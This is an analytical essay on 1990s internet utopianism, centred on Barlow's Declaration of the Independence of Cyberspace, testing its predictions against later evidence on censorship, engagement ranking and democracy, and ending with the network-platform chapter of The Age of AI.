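# Early Internet Utopianism and Its Disappointment as a Warning for AI Optimism

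## What people hoped the internet would do, and Barlow's Declaration of 1996

Early internet utopianism was the belief, common in the 1990s, that the internet would by its nature make people freer, more equal and harder to rule by force. Its political form is cyberlibertarianism, the view that users and markets should govern online life rather than states. *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, by the American writer John Perry Barlow (1996), is the best-known statement of internet utopianism. Much of what he and others expected did not happen. People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) now cite this episode as evidence, some to warn against trusting a new industry's promises, others to defend the light regulation under which the internet grew.

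In the mid-1990s the internet was still small and new to the public. *The Past and Future of the Internet* (Boyle, 2019) traces versions of the network to the 1950s, but the World Wide Web, the system of linked pages that Tim Berners-Lee invented around 1989, had no real public presence until late 1991 or 1992. In August 1994, *Cyberspace and the American Dream* (Dyson, Gilder and colleagues, 1994) put the internet at 2.2 million computers in 135 countries, with growth of 10 to 15 per cent a month, enough to at least triple its size every year. Internet Underground, a magazine of the period, gave a slower rate of doubling each year, which meant that half the people online at any moment had less than a year's experience. Commerce was just arriving, and the magazine's writer marvelled that Netscape, which made a popular web browser, had become a $5 billion company on the expectation that the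 growth would continue.

A great many early internet users were white men who could afford a computer and a connection, as Quartz's *The stirring, prescient, amazingly naive Declaration of Independence of Cyberspace* points out. Boyle (2000), in *Foucault in Cyberspace*, said that anyone who had spent time online knew the default assumptions there were libertarian.

### A hope with many authors

Barlow's Declaration followed earlier manifestos of the same kind. In one, subtitled "A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age", Dyson and her co-authors announced the death of the bureaucratic organisation. They thought knowledge was replacing matter as the source of wealth, and that cheap information would break up monopolies and mass institutions. They expected government to shrink "perhaps by 50 percent or more", but still wanted it to define property rights online and to replace price regulation of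 telecommunications with antitrust law.

In *Law And Borders*, Johnson and Post (1996) turned the hope into a legal argument. In the physical world, location settles who has power over an act, who feels its effects, who may legitimately make the rules, and how people know which rules apply. They argued that location settles none of these online. In their view, a website in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than one in Belgium does, and if Minnesota may regulate every gambling page its residents can open, so may Singapore and Iraq. They proposed that the law treat cyberspace as a separate place, and that states defer to the rules made there by users and system operators so long as those rules did not damage the vital interests of people who never visited.

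Johnson and Post made an early plea for self-regulation, which usually means that companies write, apply and police their own rules with little or no legal compulsion. They had smaller units in mind, such as newsgroups, bulletin boards and the people who ran them, and their case depended heavily on anyone who disliked the rules being able to leave easily. Where leaving is difficult or painful, they wrote, people need a voice in how others govern them.

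### The law that provoked the Declaration

Barlow had been a cattle rancher in Wyoming and a lyricist for the rock band the Grateful Dead. In 1990, after government raids on online bulletin boards, he founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, with Mitch Kapor and John Gilmore. He was in Davos, Switzerland, for the World Economic Forum when President Bill Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act on 8 February 1996. One part of the act, the Communications Decency Act, made it a crime to send or display "indecent" material online where minors could receive or see it.

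The email Barlow sent with the Declaration the next day is cruder than the Declaration itself and more specific about his grievance. He told his friends that the Act made it punishable by a $250,000 fine to use online any of the seven words barred from broadcasting, to discuss abortion openly, or to mention bodily functions in any but clinical terms. He said he had heard worse from senators in the Senate cafeteria. He was loose with the details. In a later interview that Quartz quotes, he put the fine at $100,000, and his email didn't mention minors, although the Declaration did accuse legislators of handing to bureaucracies the parental duties they were too cowardly to take on themselves. He mainly objected that legislators had no standing to make a law for users when they had no idea who those users were or where their conversation took place. He asked his friends to pass the text on, with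 or without his name, and hoped it would become "a great shout equal to the idiocy they have just inflicted upon us". People copied the Declaration onto tens of thousands of websites.

Barlow was on the winning side of the dispute over this law. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the US Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions for violating the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. It left other parts of the Act in place, including Section 230, which later became central to American internet policy. The justices described the internet as a vast platform from which anyone with a connected computer could address an audience of millions. In *Inventing the Future*, Cindy Cohn (2019), who worked with Barlow for decades and led EFF, suggests that his vision "arguably" helped bring the Court to this view, along with some strong legal strategy. She is right to be cautious, since the judgment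 can't show whether the Declaration had any influence. The victory also fits poorly with the Declaration's argument, because Barlow had told governments to leave cyberspace alone, and here a government's court protected speech there by applying that government's own constitution.

### What the Declaration claims

In *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998), an early legal reply to writers such as Johnson and Post, Jack Goldsmith noted that the "regulation skeptics" made both descriptive and normative claims. The descriptive claims were that territorial law makes no sense online or leads to hopeless confusion. The normative claims were about what states may rightly do. The same distinction is useful for Barlow's text, where one sentence can contain both a moral claim and a factual one, and applying it there yields six claims.

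1. States have no right to rule online. Barlow rested this on consent: governments draw their just powers from the governed, and nobody online had given theirs. The claim is moral, so no later event can refute it, but one can ask whether it holds together. The people online were also citizens of somewhere, and Barlow granted that they would go on consenting to rule "over our bodies".

2. States have no means of enforcement that users need fear. This is a claim of fact, about 1996 as much as about the future. Barlow's reason was that online identities have no bodies, so that nobody can coerce them. Cohn, his ally, calls the assertion factually wrong: a government could hold people to account for what they did online as long as their feet touched the ground in its jurisdiction.

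3. Order will arise from users' own ethics. Here Barlow made a prediction and named a mechanism, "ethics, enlightened self-interest, and the commonweal", with the Golden Rule as the one law that everybody online would recognise. He also believed that unwritten codes already kept better order than governments could impose. If half the population was new each year, those codes had to survive a flood of people who had never learned them.

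4. Anyone may enter, whatever their race, wealth, military power or birth. "We are creating" such a world, Barlow wrote, which is partly a statement of purpose and partly a forecast. The part about wealth is the easiest to check, because access has a price. Equal treatment after entry is a further matter, and a harder one to measure.

5. Censorship at the borders will soon fail. This is the plainest prediction and the most exposed. Barlow listed seven countries, China, Russia and Singapore among them, that were putting up "guard posts at the frontiers of Cyberspace", and he said that these would hold only "for a small time", because digital media would soon cover the world. He gave no date. Johnson and Post made a more careful version of the same forecast: control would probably prove futile, at least in countries that hoped to take part in global commerce, since the alternatives were to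 cut off the network entirely or to impose one's will on the whole of it.

6. The result will be more humane. The promise is that users "will create a civilization of the Mind in Cyberspace". The comparison with governments comes in the next sentence, which opens with "May it be" and is grammatically a wish. To test it at all one would first have to agree on what counts as humane.

Of the six claims, one is wholly moral, one is about the powers that states already had, and the other four mix prediction with aspiration in different amounts. This matters for judging the text later, because even if border censorship turns out to work and Barlow misjudged what the police could do, it doesn't follow that states had a right to police online speech.

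None of the six is about companies, which Quartz considers the Declaration's biggest conceptual weakness. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued three years later that law, social norms, markets, and the "architecture" of software code all shape conduct online. Barlow wrote about law and norms, which he treated as opposites, but said almost nothing about markets or architecture. Firms appear in his text mainly as the "obsolete information industries" that depend on copyright, and he expected them to lose.

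### The early critics

Two sets of critics noticed the gap at the time. Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, media scholars in London, published *The Californian Ideology* in *Mute* in 1995, before the Declaration existed, so they were criticizing a current of opinion and not Barlow's text. They described a creed that joined hippie radicalism to free-market economics. It held that the internet would be both an open meeting place for everyone and a marketplace without a state. They objected that the creed's hero, Thomas Jefferson, wrote about liberty and owned slaves. *Notes on “The Californian Ideology”* (2020), a reader's summary, describes the target of their charge as an elitist ideology founded on exclusion. Barbrook and Cameron also objected that the American federal government had paid for most of the network's first two decades, which is hard to reconcile with Barlow's description of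 cyberspace as "an act of nature". Schneider (2023), who interviewed Barbrook, reports in *Polemic Becomes Canon* that he was ambivalent about the ideology he had attacked.

The Jefferson argument is weaker as a forecast than it looks, because an idea of freedom that once coexisted with slavery need not exclude people the next time it is used. The argument does give a reason to ask whose work is left out and who can afford to join. The Declaration offers only the assurance that all may enter.

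Langdon Winner, a political theorist of technology, introduced the word "cyberlibertarianism" into the debate in 1997. *Mythinformation in the high-tech era* (Winner, 1984) had already attacked the idea that personal computers would cure social ills. The polemical blog essay *The Intolerable Hypocrisy of Cyberlibertarianism* breaks the creed he described into four beliefs: that the technology cannot be stopped and people must keep up, that its purpose is to liberate the individual, that free markets will sort out the rest, and that harmonious, decentralised communities will follow. The fourth does not obviously follow from the other three. Winner also thought the enthusiasts showed little interest in who would gain, who would lose and who would decide.

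Winner's sharpest criticism of the 1994 Magna Carta was that it took rights that make sense for individuals and used them on behalf of very large firms (passages reproduced in Fernhout, 2010, *Langdon Winner's homepage essay on cyberlibertarianism*). The Magna Carta said that the people, not the government, own cyberspace, but it meant private ownership, and the private owners turned out to be cable and telephone companies. It even called it "socially elitist" for the government to force those two industries to compete when they could be building a network together. Winner asked what had become of the promised collapse of large, centralised structures, given that Time Warner was absorbing Turner Broadcasting and Disney had taken over ABC.

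Winner read the passage about cable and telephone companies correctly, but he was somewhat unfair to the rest of the document. Dyson and colleagues wanted antitrust law to police telecommunications, admitted that no sensible framework for doing so yet existed, and argued that a joint network would bring fast connections to people of modest means sooner. But they had made everything depend on competition and then asked for an exception where the stakes were largest. The criticism applies less strongly to Barlow, who did not argue for cable companies and, according to Cohn, had no love for monopolies or cartels. His milder fault was that he hardly considered them.

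### A forecast or a rallying cry?

Barlow answered the charge of naivety several times, and his answers varied. Within months of the Declaration, he wrote in *Wired* that he might have put some things more temperately or left them out, but that he was not sorry; Crump (1996) reprints the passage in *John Perry Barlow's Declaration of Independence for Cyberspace*. Ten years on, in Cato Unbound's *I Still Believe* (2006), he joked about "those foolish '90's" but maintained that the internet was a liberating force. He gave his fullest answer in 2015, in a letter to the *Washington Post* that Cohn quotes at length. He said he had known all along that he and his friends were helping to build the most complete surveillance system imaginable. Because a good way to invent the future is to predict it, he wrote, "I predicted Utopia, hoping to give Liberty a running start".

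Cohn builds her defence on that letter. She argues that critics attack a straw man, and that Barlow was trying to bring about a good future against forces he knew to be strong. She had once worried about his rhetoric herself. As a lawyer, she was trying to tie online speech to existing American rights, and a claim that existing law did not reach cyberspace put those rights at risk. She later decided that she and Barlow had been trying to persuade different audiences. Techdirt's *The Barlowian Internet* also argues that Barlow was urging people toward a particular future and never suggested it was inevitable.

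Barlow gave this explanation nineteen years later, in a letter replying to a hostile article, so it is weak evidence of what he thought in 1996. The covering email is better evidence, and it supports him. In it he mocked his own "characteristic grandiosity" and offered the text as one means of defence in a war that Congress had started. He had also founded an organisation in response to government raids, so it is hard to believe he thought governments had no methods worth fearing. In a 2016 interview quoted by Boing Boing, he said that success had never been "a slam dunk", which fits the letter, but he also confessed to "a kind of Marxist sense of the inevitability" of a global commons not particularly subservient to governments. That belief was a forecast, and he seems to have meant it. He probably believed that such a commons was coming and exaggerated how soon.

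A forecast is naive if the evidence does not support it. But if Cohn is right that Barlow's text was an instrument, it should be judged as a rallying cry, by whether its aim was good, whether its words could help achieve that aim, and what harm they did. The six claims differ again on the second test. If enough users believed that they could govern themselves decently and stay open to newcomers, the belief might have helped to make it true, because the outcome depended partly on them. But users' beliefs could not take away a government's power to arrest somebody or to filter traffic at a border, so the claims about those powers must still be judged by the evidence, whatever Barlow intended.

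The harm done by the Declaration is harder to assess. A prediction encourages only people who take it as a prediction, so an author's private doubts do not protect the readers he persuades. Barlow taught his readers to watch governments. Cohn thinks that was reasonable in the mid-1990s, when governments were the largest visible threat, and she credits the focus with winning legal protections that might not otherwise exist. She also says that EFF now has to deal with centralised corporate power as a separate danger, and the Declaration gave its readers almost no guidance on that.

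## Which hopes failed and which held

Barlow told governments that they had no means of enforcement online that users need fear. Within five years a French judge had shown otherwise.

### Enforcement through companies, cables and banks

In 2000 Yahoo, then one of the most visited sites on the web, ran a US-based auction service where people sold Nazi flags, medals and uniforms. French criminal law forbids exhibiting Nazi insignia, and anyone in France could open the pages. Two French associations, the League Against Racism and Antisemitism and the Union of Jewish Students of France, sued Yahoo in Paris. Yahoo argued, much as Johnson and Post would have, that its servers were in America, that it could not tell which visitors were French, and that it could obey French law only by imposing it on everybody.

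Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez asked three technical experts, including Vint Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols, whether Yahoo could identify its French visitors. They estimated that it could identify about 70 per cent of them from their network addresses, and nearly 90 per cent if it also asked visitors their nationality. Yahoo was already guessing which visitors were French so that it could show them advertisements in French. In November 2000 Gomez gave the company three months to block French users from the Nazi memorabilia on its auction site. After that, it would owe 100,000 francs for each day it failed to comply.

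Yahoo banned Nazi items from its auctions for all users in January 2001 but denied that the French judgment was the reason. The denial is doubtful, since Yahoo earned money in France and had a sizeable subsidiary there. An American trial judge declared the French order unenforceable in the United States, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 2006, five years after the ban.

Jack Goldsmith, who had answered the regulation skeptics in 1998, and Tim Wu, another law professor, opened *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) with this case. They argued more generally that a government can police online material through intermediaries such as network carriers, search engines and card companies, so it seldom needs to catch the people who post or read it. These firms keep staff, equipment and bank accounts inside the country, so the government can threaten them until they comply. For instance, New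 York could not easily prosecute offshore casinos, so its attorney general pursued Citibank, which agreed in 2002 to refuse online gambling charges on its credit cards.

Goldsmith and Wu did not claim that such control is complete. They thought that law, both online and offline, mostly works by making what it forbids more expensive and difficult, and that this is usually enough. They were fairly cheerful about it, since people in different countries want different rules and commerce needs courts. Their account of the auction site eBay counts against another of Barlow's hopes, that users' own ethics would keep order. eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, began by trusting members to rate one another and settle their own disputes. Fraud grew with the site, and the company eventually hired investigators and relied on the police.

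Governments have since become much more practised at this. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the latest edition of an annual survey by the American organisation Freedom House, reports that in July 2025 the president of Kyrgyzstan ordered every provider to send its international traffic through a single company, which the state had nationalised that same month. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, in force since December 2025, is enforced through the platforms, which had deleted about 5 million accounts under it by March 2026. Yet in one early survey 85 per cent of under-16s were still using social media. That result is a problem for Goldsmith and Wu's "usually enough", because it suggests that a state can have a great deal of power over a company and rather less over its users.

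### Censorship at the border

Barlow expected censors' border controls to work for only a short time. China's Great Firewall, which blocks foreign sites, has been running since 2003, though for much of that time it was not hard to bypass. Chen and Yang (2018) reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship* that no Chinese law explicitly regulated circumvention tools when their study began, and that even the most expensive tools cost only about $25 a month. Still, only about 3 per cent of Chinese internet users regularly bought one. Fear or cost might explain this, or most people might not have had much interest in the blocked sites.

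To find out, the two economists recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities in late 2015, most from one of the best in the country. They set aside the 331 who already used a tool to get around censorship and gave a random two-thirds of the others a good one, free for 18 months. They also picked a random two-thirds to receive four months of encouragement to read foreign news, first through newsletters about blocked sites and then through short quizzes, worth $2.50 a round, whose answers were on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. The tool's server logged the foreign sites that students visited through it.

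Access alone changed very little. Only 55 per cent of the students who got the tool without encouragement activated it, whereas 86 per cent of those who won a free video-streaming subscription at the same time activated the subscription within a week. Even among active users of the tool, fewer than 5 per cent regularly visited foreign news sites. The quizzes changed this, but the newsletters did not. Encouraged students who had activated the tool went from spending almost no time on the *New York Times* to reading it for 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading it after the payments stopped. At the end, about 23 per cent of the encouraged students paid to renew their access. The encouraged students had also become more sceptical of the government and more inclined to leave for graduate school abroad. On a combined ranking of knowledge, beliefs and attitudes, the median student with both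 access and encouragement moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

Fear is a poor explanation for this. A payment of $2.50 is too little to justify a real political risk, and 69 per cent of the students who answered a direct question said they did not completely trust the central government. The share was almost the same when the researchers asked in a way that hid individual answers. However, these were elite students, about a quarter dropped out before the final survey, and encryption prevented Chen and Yang from seeing what anyone read on Google or Twitter, so they may have missed some political reading. The *American Economic Review* published the study in 2019, and conditions for users of such tools may well have changed since.

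Barlow had written of liberty as a virus, and Chen and Yang measured how readily censored news spread between roommates. If one student followed foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. In their model, that effect is too weak for the news to spread through the student population, even if many more students got access, though encouraging every student to read foreign news would have been enough. As Yang told the American Economic Association, "We have to carefully think about the demand for information too." The firewall is therefore stronger than Barlow supposed, but it depends on people not looking for foreign news, which makes it more fragile than it appears.

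Johnson and Post expected governments to face a choice between controlling the network and taking part in global commerce. China avoided the choice by leaving many circumvention tools alone most of the time. Chen and Yang presume it did so because businesses needed them. Iran has avoided the choice more crudely. According to Vesteinsson, its government cut most of the population off from the internet for about 88 days from February 2026, during a war with the United States and Israel. By May, telecommunications companies were offering "Internet Pro" packages at five times the normal price to customers who consented to surveillance.

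Freedom House found that internet freedom worldwide declined in 2026 for the 16th year running, with conditions worse in 16 of the 38 countries it assessed and better in 8. *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (2025) had counted 27 declines and 17 gains among 72 countries, but the survey has since paused its coverage of 34 countries, so the two sets of counts don't show a trend. The scores come from 21 questions about each country and involve judgement, and the series starts too late to show whether the internet made people freer when the optimists were writing. Barlow had expected free communication to weaken repressive states. Bangladesh improved most in both editions, but much of its gain in online freedom came after an uprising had already overthrown the government in August 2024.

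### A more humane conversation

The usual explanation for why the internet did not become the humane place Barlow hoped for starts with how web services made money. Early services found it hard to charge because users could easily switch to a rival, small card payments cost too much to process, and services that connect people had to grow quickly to survive. So most of the big ones were free and sold advertising. An advertising business earns more the longer people stay and the more it knows about them. Because people's time is limited, even services as different as a video site and a social network competed for it. They did so partly through engagement ranking, ordering what users see by how likely it is to hold their attention or make them react.

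If anger makes people react, a system that optimises for reactions will tend to show them more of it, even if nobody wants an angrier public. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a political version of this loop, in which people engage with posts that match their views, the algorithm treats the engagement as a good sign, and they get more of the same. Few people dispute the business history, but the evidence that ranking makes people think worse of one another is thinner than the idea's popularity would suggest.

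Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would want to leave the site for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, then paid a random subset to do it. Those who left spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They held less polarised political views but knew less about the news. They also reported a small gain in well-being, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, found an even smaller gain in a 2020 experiment that compared people who left Facebook for six weeks with people who left for one. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations.

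Someone who leaves Facebook gives up everything else on it along with the ranking, so these experiments cannot isolate the effect of ranking. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) came closer in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. For about seven weeks in summer 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X, formerly Twitter, to the platform's ranked feed or a chronological one, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, as the advertising account predicts. It also moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but it did not make them more hostile to the other party.

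Switching the ranking off did not change any of the political attitudes measured among people already used to it. Gauthier and colleagues have a good explanation, which is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. That may be why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which took people off the ranked feed, found no political effects. Still, the positive result rests on about 1,200 people who had turned down X's default feed before the study began, and such people may be unusual. It also comes from a single platform a few months after Elon Musk bought it, and another company's ranking might shift opinion in a different direction or not at all.

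Piccardi and colleagues changed the content of the feed more directly in a 2025 study in *Science*. They built a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices, and moved those posts down or up X users' feeds for a week during the 2024 American election campaign. Of the 1,256 participants, those who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than a control group, on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in American partisan feeling, but the confidence intervals extend nearly to zero, and nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

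In their data, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones, which fits poorly with the simplest version of the advertising story. Ranking could therefore be promoting political posts, about a third of them hostile in these feeds, without favouring hostility itself. Ranking the hostile posts lower did not measurably reduce engagement either, so a platform could probably afford to do it.

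These experiments all change some people's feeds and leave everyone else's unchanged. They therefore cannot measure what happens once politicians and newspapers start tailoring what they write to the ranking, which may well be the larger effect. Engagement ranking has plausibly made online politics somewhat nastier, but the experiments do not support the stronger claim that it is the main reason people with different politics dislike each other.

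### Democracy

Many people in the 1990s also expected the internet to spread democracy. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) covers 496 articles on this question. Most of the relevant ones linked digital media to more political participation, from sharing a post to protesting under an oppressive regime, and a smaller majority linked it to more political knowledge. Most also linked it to lower trust in institutions, more polarisation, more hate and more support for populists. Only 24 articles offered causal evidence, which mostly agreed with the rest. The benefits appeared mainly in emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, and the harms mainly in Europe and the United States.

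This tally gives tiny effects the same weight as big ones. It may also slightly overstate the benefits. For outcomes such as participation and knowledge, studies that did not share their data reported 103 beneficial associations and 33 harmful ones, while studies that shared their data reported 19 beneficial and 14 harmful. Researchers had registered their plans in advance for only 13 of the 354 associations in the review's main comparison.

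Whether a loss of trust is bad news depends on whom people had been trusting. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019) examined this in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, using surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Mobile internet fast enough for browsing and video reached different regions of the same country at different times, so they could compare regions before and after it arrived. They checked their results using lightning frequency, since frequent strikes damage equipment and slow network construction for reasons unrelated to politics. An average expansion of coverage cut confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from a mean of 51 per cent.

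The effect varied widely between countries. Confidence did not fall where the state censored the internet, and it fell most where the internet was open but the state controlled newspapers and television. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, approval of the government rose. Guriev and colleagues also found that actual corruption scandals changed people's perceptions more in regions with internet coverage. These results suggest that citizens were learning what their governments were really like, roughly as the optimists had hoped.

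The European election results are harder to fit into that picture. In an average region, the spread of mobile internet reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points. It raised the share of right-wing populists by 4.6 points and of left-wing populists by 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. If voters were simply learning that their government was bad, some of them should have moved to the ordinary opposition. Guriev and colleagues say that information alone cannot fully explain the pattern, and they had no data to test how much false stories contributed. Governing parties in democracies therefore had reason to worry about mobile internet, as did dictators who left it uncensored.

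### What did arrive

The hope that anyone could get online has held up fairly well. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated in 2025 that about 6 billion people, roughly three-quarters of humanity, were using the internet, compared with a small minority in the mid-1990s. Those still offline are disproportionately poor and rural, so wealth still affects who gets access, although Barlow said it would not.

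Once online, people got cheap access to knowledge, and Wikipedia is the clearest case. Volunteers have written and policed it since 2001, in more than 300 languages, and a non-profit foundation runs it on donations, without advertising. When *Nature* asked experts in 2005 to check 42 science entries, they found about four inaccuracies per article in Wikipedia and three in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, although Britannica disputed the method. The encouraged students in Chen and Yang's experiment began to spend more time on Wikipedia, apparently to look up censored history. Wikipedia is also the best evidence for Barlow's belief that users could keep order by their own ethics. But its users needed many written rules and administrators who can ban people, which is closer to the self-governing communities Johnson and Post described than to a Golden Rule that everyone simply recognises.

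The internet also made it much easier to organise. One of the most consistent findings in the review by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues is that digital media increases political participation. Easier organising also helps bad causes. One Russian study in the review found that social media increased xenophobic violence in places where nationalist feeling was already strong, especially attacks by larger groups, which suggests that people were using it to coordinate. Organising doesn't guarantee success either. Iranians arranged demonstrations partly through social media in January 2026, and the government shut down the network for 20 days and killed thousands of people.

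Defenders of the early internet object that critics never specify the better internet that was supposedly available. This is a strong reply to the general verdict that the internet was a mistake. Anyone who would give up engagement ranking has to say who would have paid for free search, maps and video instead, and whether the poorer half of the world would have had them. The real alternatives were not obviously better. France's Minitel, a national network of the 1980s, billed people through their telephone accounts and so did not need to rely on advertising, but anyone who wanted to offer a service on it had to go through the state telephone operator.

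The objection is a weaker defense of the 1990s forecasts, because they made definite claims about police powers and border controls that we can check without imagining another internet. It is also weaker against narrow criticisms than sweeping ones. Piccardi and colleagues specified a slightly better feed and tested it on real users, and Wikipedia has worked without advertising for a quarter of a century. Neither example shows that an entire internet could have run that way.

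## Network platforms in The Age of AI

Barlow wrote almost nothing about companies, but *The Age of AI* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, 2021) devotes a chapter to them, "Global Network Platforms". Henry Kissinger was US Secretary of State in the 1970s. Eric Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and later chaired a government commission on AI and national security. Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist, was the first dean of the computing college at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

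Kissinger came to the subject as a critic of Google. At a conference in 2016 he was trying to avoid a lecture on AI when Schmidt urged him to go back in. Schmidt then invited him to speak at Google, which Kissinger considered a threat to civilisation. In an interview with TIME, *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade*, he said he thought it extremely dangerous for one company to supply information and adjust it to what the public wanted or found plausible. Google's engineers explained to him that the selection was not arbitrary, but he still feared a private organisation having such power.

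### How a few services come to serve everyone

A network platform is a digital service that gives users value by gathering them in large numbers, often across borders. Kissinger and colleagues begin with the network effect, in which each new user makes the service more useful to the others, so people join the one others already use. They see no inherent reason for this growth to stop at a border, because anyone with a connection can reach the service and the company can offer it in several languages. The main obstacles are governments and incompatible technology. Each kind of service, such as social media or video streaming, therefore tends to end up with a few global providers and perhaps some local ones.

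A calculation, not taken from the book, shows why size can matter so much. A service with n users has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of users, so one that grows by half, from 40 users to 60, more than doubles its possible pairs, from 780 to 1,770. But the number of pairs doesn't measure value, since most people have no wish to contact most other people. Suppose the 60 users live in six towns of ten and care only about their neighbours. Then only 270 of the pairs matter, and a rival that signs up all ten people in one town serves them as well as the larger service does.

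The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, makes much the same objection about real platforms. It argues that network effects are now highly localised, and that people with several devices and apps can switch more easily than when they did everything on a desktop computer. So the book's argument is more convincing for a video site with a worldwide audience than for a taxi app, whose passengers gain nothing from drivers in another city.

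Strong network effects also weaken Johnson and Post's case for self-governing online communities, which relied on people being able to leave easily. A user who leaves a large platform loses touch with everyone who stays.

### How software selects what people see

The operators of these platforms increasingly use AI to decide what to show each user. Kissinger and colleagues compare this selection to hiring a tour guide, who might take one visitor to historic sites and another to religious ones. A guide can also avoid the slums, and in an authoritarian country may be a government minder. Online, the selection reinforces itself, because the software learns from what people have already chosen. Two people with slightly different interests can end up with quite different ideas of what is going on.

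Developers give the software a goal, known as an objective function, and it finds its own way of meeting it. Users mostly judge the software by whether its results are useful, and even the developers can explain its workings only in general terms. *The Age of AI* therefore argues that people should ask what goal the operators have set, who designed the system and which regulations apply to it.

Schmidt was blunter about why the results are often bad in public than he and his co-authors were in print. In the book they say that platforms may promote hate and division "inadvertently", and that algorithms favour dramatic and emotional material because people want stimulation. Soon after publication, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology*, Schmidt said that a company maximises revenue through engagement, and engagement through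 outrage. This explanation includes the commercial motive, which the book plays down, but it is too simple, because Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones.

### From dependence to separate realities

Many countries rely on platforms designed and hosted abroad. Schmidt (2022) restated this part of the chapter in *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security*, explaining that such countries depend partly on foreign regulators for access, key inputs and updates. *The Age of AI* gives the example of a foreign transport platform that learns which consumers need which products and automates the deliveries, until the economy cannot easily function without it.

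Kissinger and colleagues observe that other countries increasingly treat American platforms as representatives of the United States, although in many cases the government's role "was confined to staying out of their way". Barlow had asked for this restraint, but it did not stop other states from seeing the resulting companies as instruments of American power.

If a country cannot do without a platform, anyone who can threaten to withdraw it has leverage over that country. The government where the company is based can use this leverage without owning the company, by pressuring it much as France pressured Yahoo. Schmidt calls this power hypothetical and offers no case in which a government has used it. A government that carried out the threat would give every other country a reason to find another supplier.

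The Age of AI describes three options for a country with no large platforms of its own. It can rely less on platforms that might give an adversary leverage, accept the vulnerability, or try to balance one foreign threat against another. In his essay, Schmidt wrote that Europe has talent and powerful regulators, but that its many languages and separate national rules make it hard for a new platform to grow there. He thought India was large enough to support its own platforms.

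If enough governments restrict foreign platforms, users may end up in regional groups with different companies, technical standards and AI systems. An industry founded on the idea of community could finish by "uniting blocs of users in separate realities". Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, notes the irony in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, his review of the book, writing that "technologies of connectivity are dividing the world anew".

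The Age of AI comes closest here to discussing the disappointment of 1990s internet optimism. Elsewhere, it says that people initially saw the technology as a means to "the transcendence of national differences" and the spread of objective truth. It warns that the technology may instead leave civilisations and individuals in "mutually unintelligible realities".

Decent evidence supports the warning about civilisations. China already has its own platforms behind a firewall, and few of the students in Chen and Yang's study sought out foreign news unprompted, so the separation could last without much coercion. The evidence for the warning about individuals is weaker. People's opinions have moved only slightly when researchers have changed their feeds, which is far from people being unable to understand one another.

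### What Schmidt got wrong

In the TIME interview, Schmidt said he had not expected governments to use the internet to interfere in elections, or the internet to power the anti-vaccine movement. He said "I was wrong" about each. The interviewer suggested that Google had helped cause the problem Schmidt was describing by successfully delivering so much information so quickly. Schmidt agreed that he was "guilty", along with many others, of building platforms that were sometimes too fast for people to understand.

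Schmidt had been more hopeful eight years earlier. In *The New Digital Age* (2013), he and his Google colleague Jared Cohen predicted that attempts to restrict people's access to the internet would always fail in the long run, which is close to Barlow's forecast about border censorship. But they also expected governments to attack one another online and to wall off parts of the network. Schmidt's admission is therefore fairly narrow, because he had thought about hostile governments but not about this use of the internet.

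Kissinger asked Schmidt what he would have done if he had known. Schmidt first said he didn't know, then that he could have built different products, lobbied differently or raised the alarm. He was confident that "We're not going to miss the next one," reasoning that people in his field can usually predict technology five or ten years ahead. But his mistakes had been about what governments and campaigners would do with the internet, and a better technical forecast would not have corrected them. Kissinger doubted whether anyone could have foreseen the political changes.

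### What the authors propose

Much of what they propose is discussion. Kissinger's model was the Saturday afternoon meetings early in the nuclear age, where professors from Harvard, MIT and Caltech discussed what to do about the new weapons and came up with the idea of arms control. He and Schmidt wanted similar groups of scientists and policymakers for AI, and Schmidt also wanted to include economists, philosophers and anthropologists. The book recommends a commission to keep the country competitive in AI and to study the technology's wider effects. It also recommends that the leaders of rival states talk regularly before any crisis and agree on ways to keep military decisions slow enough for humans to make them.

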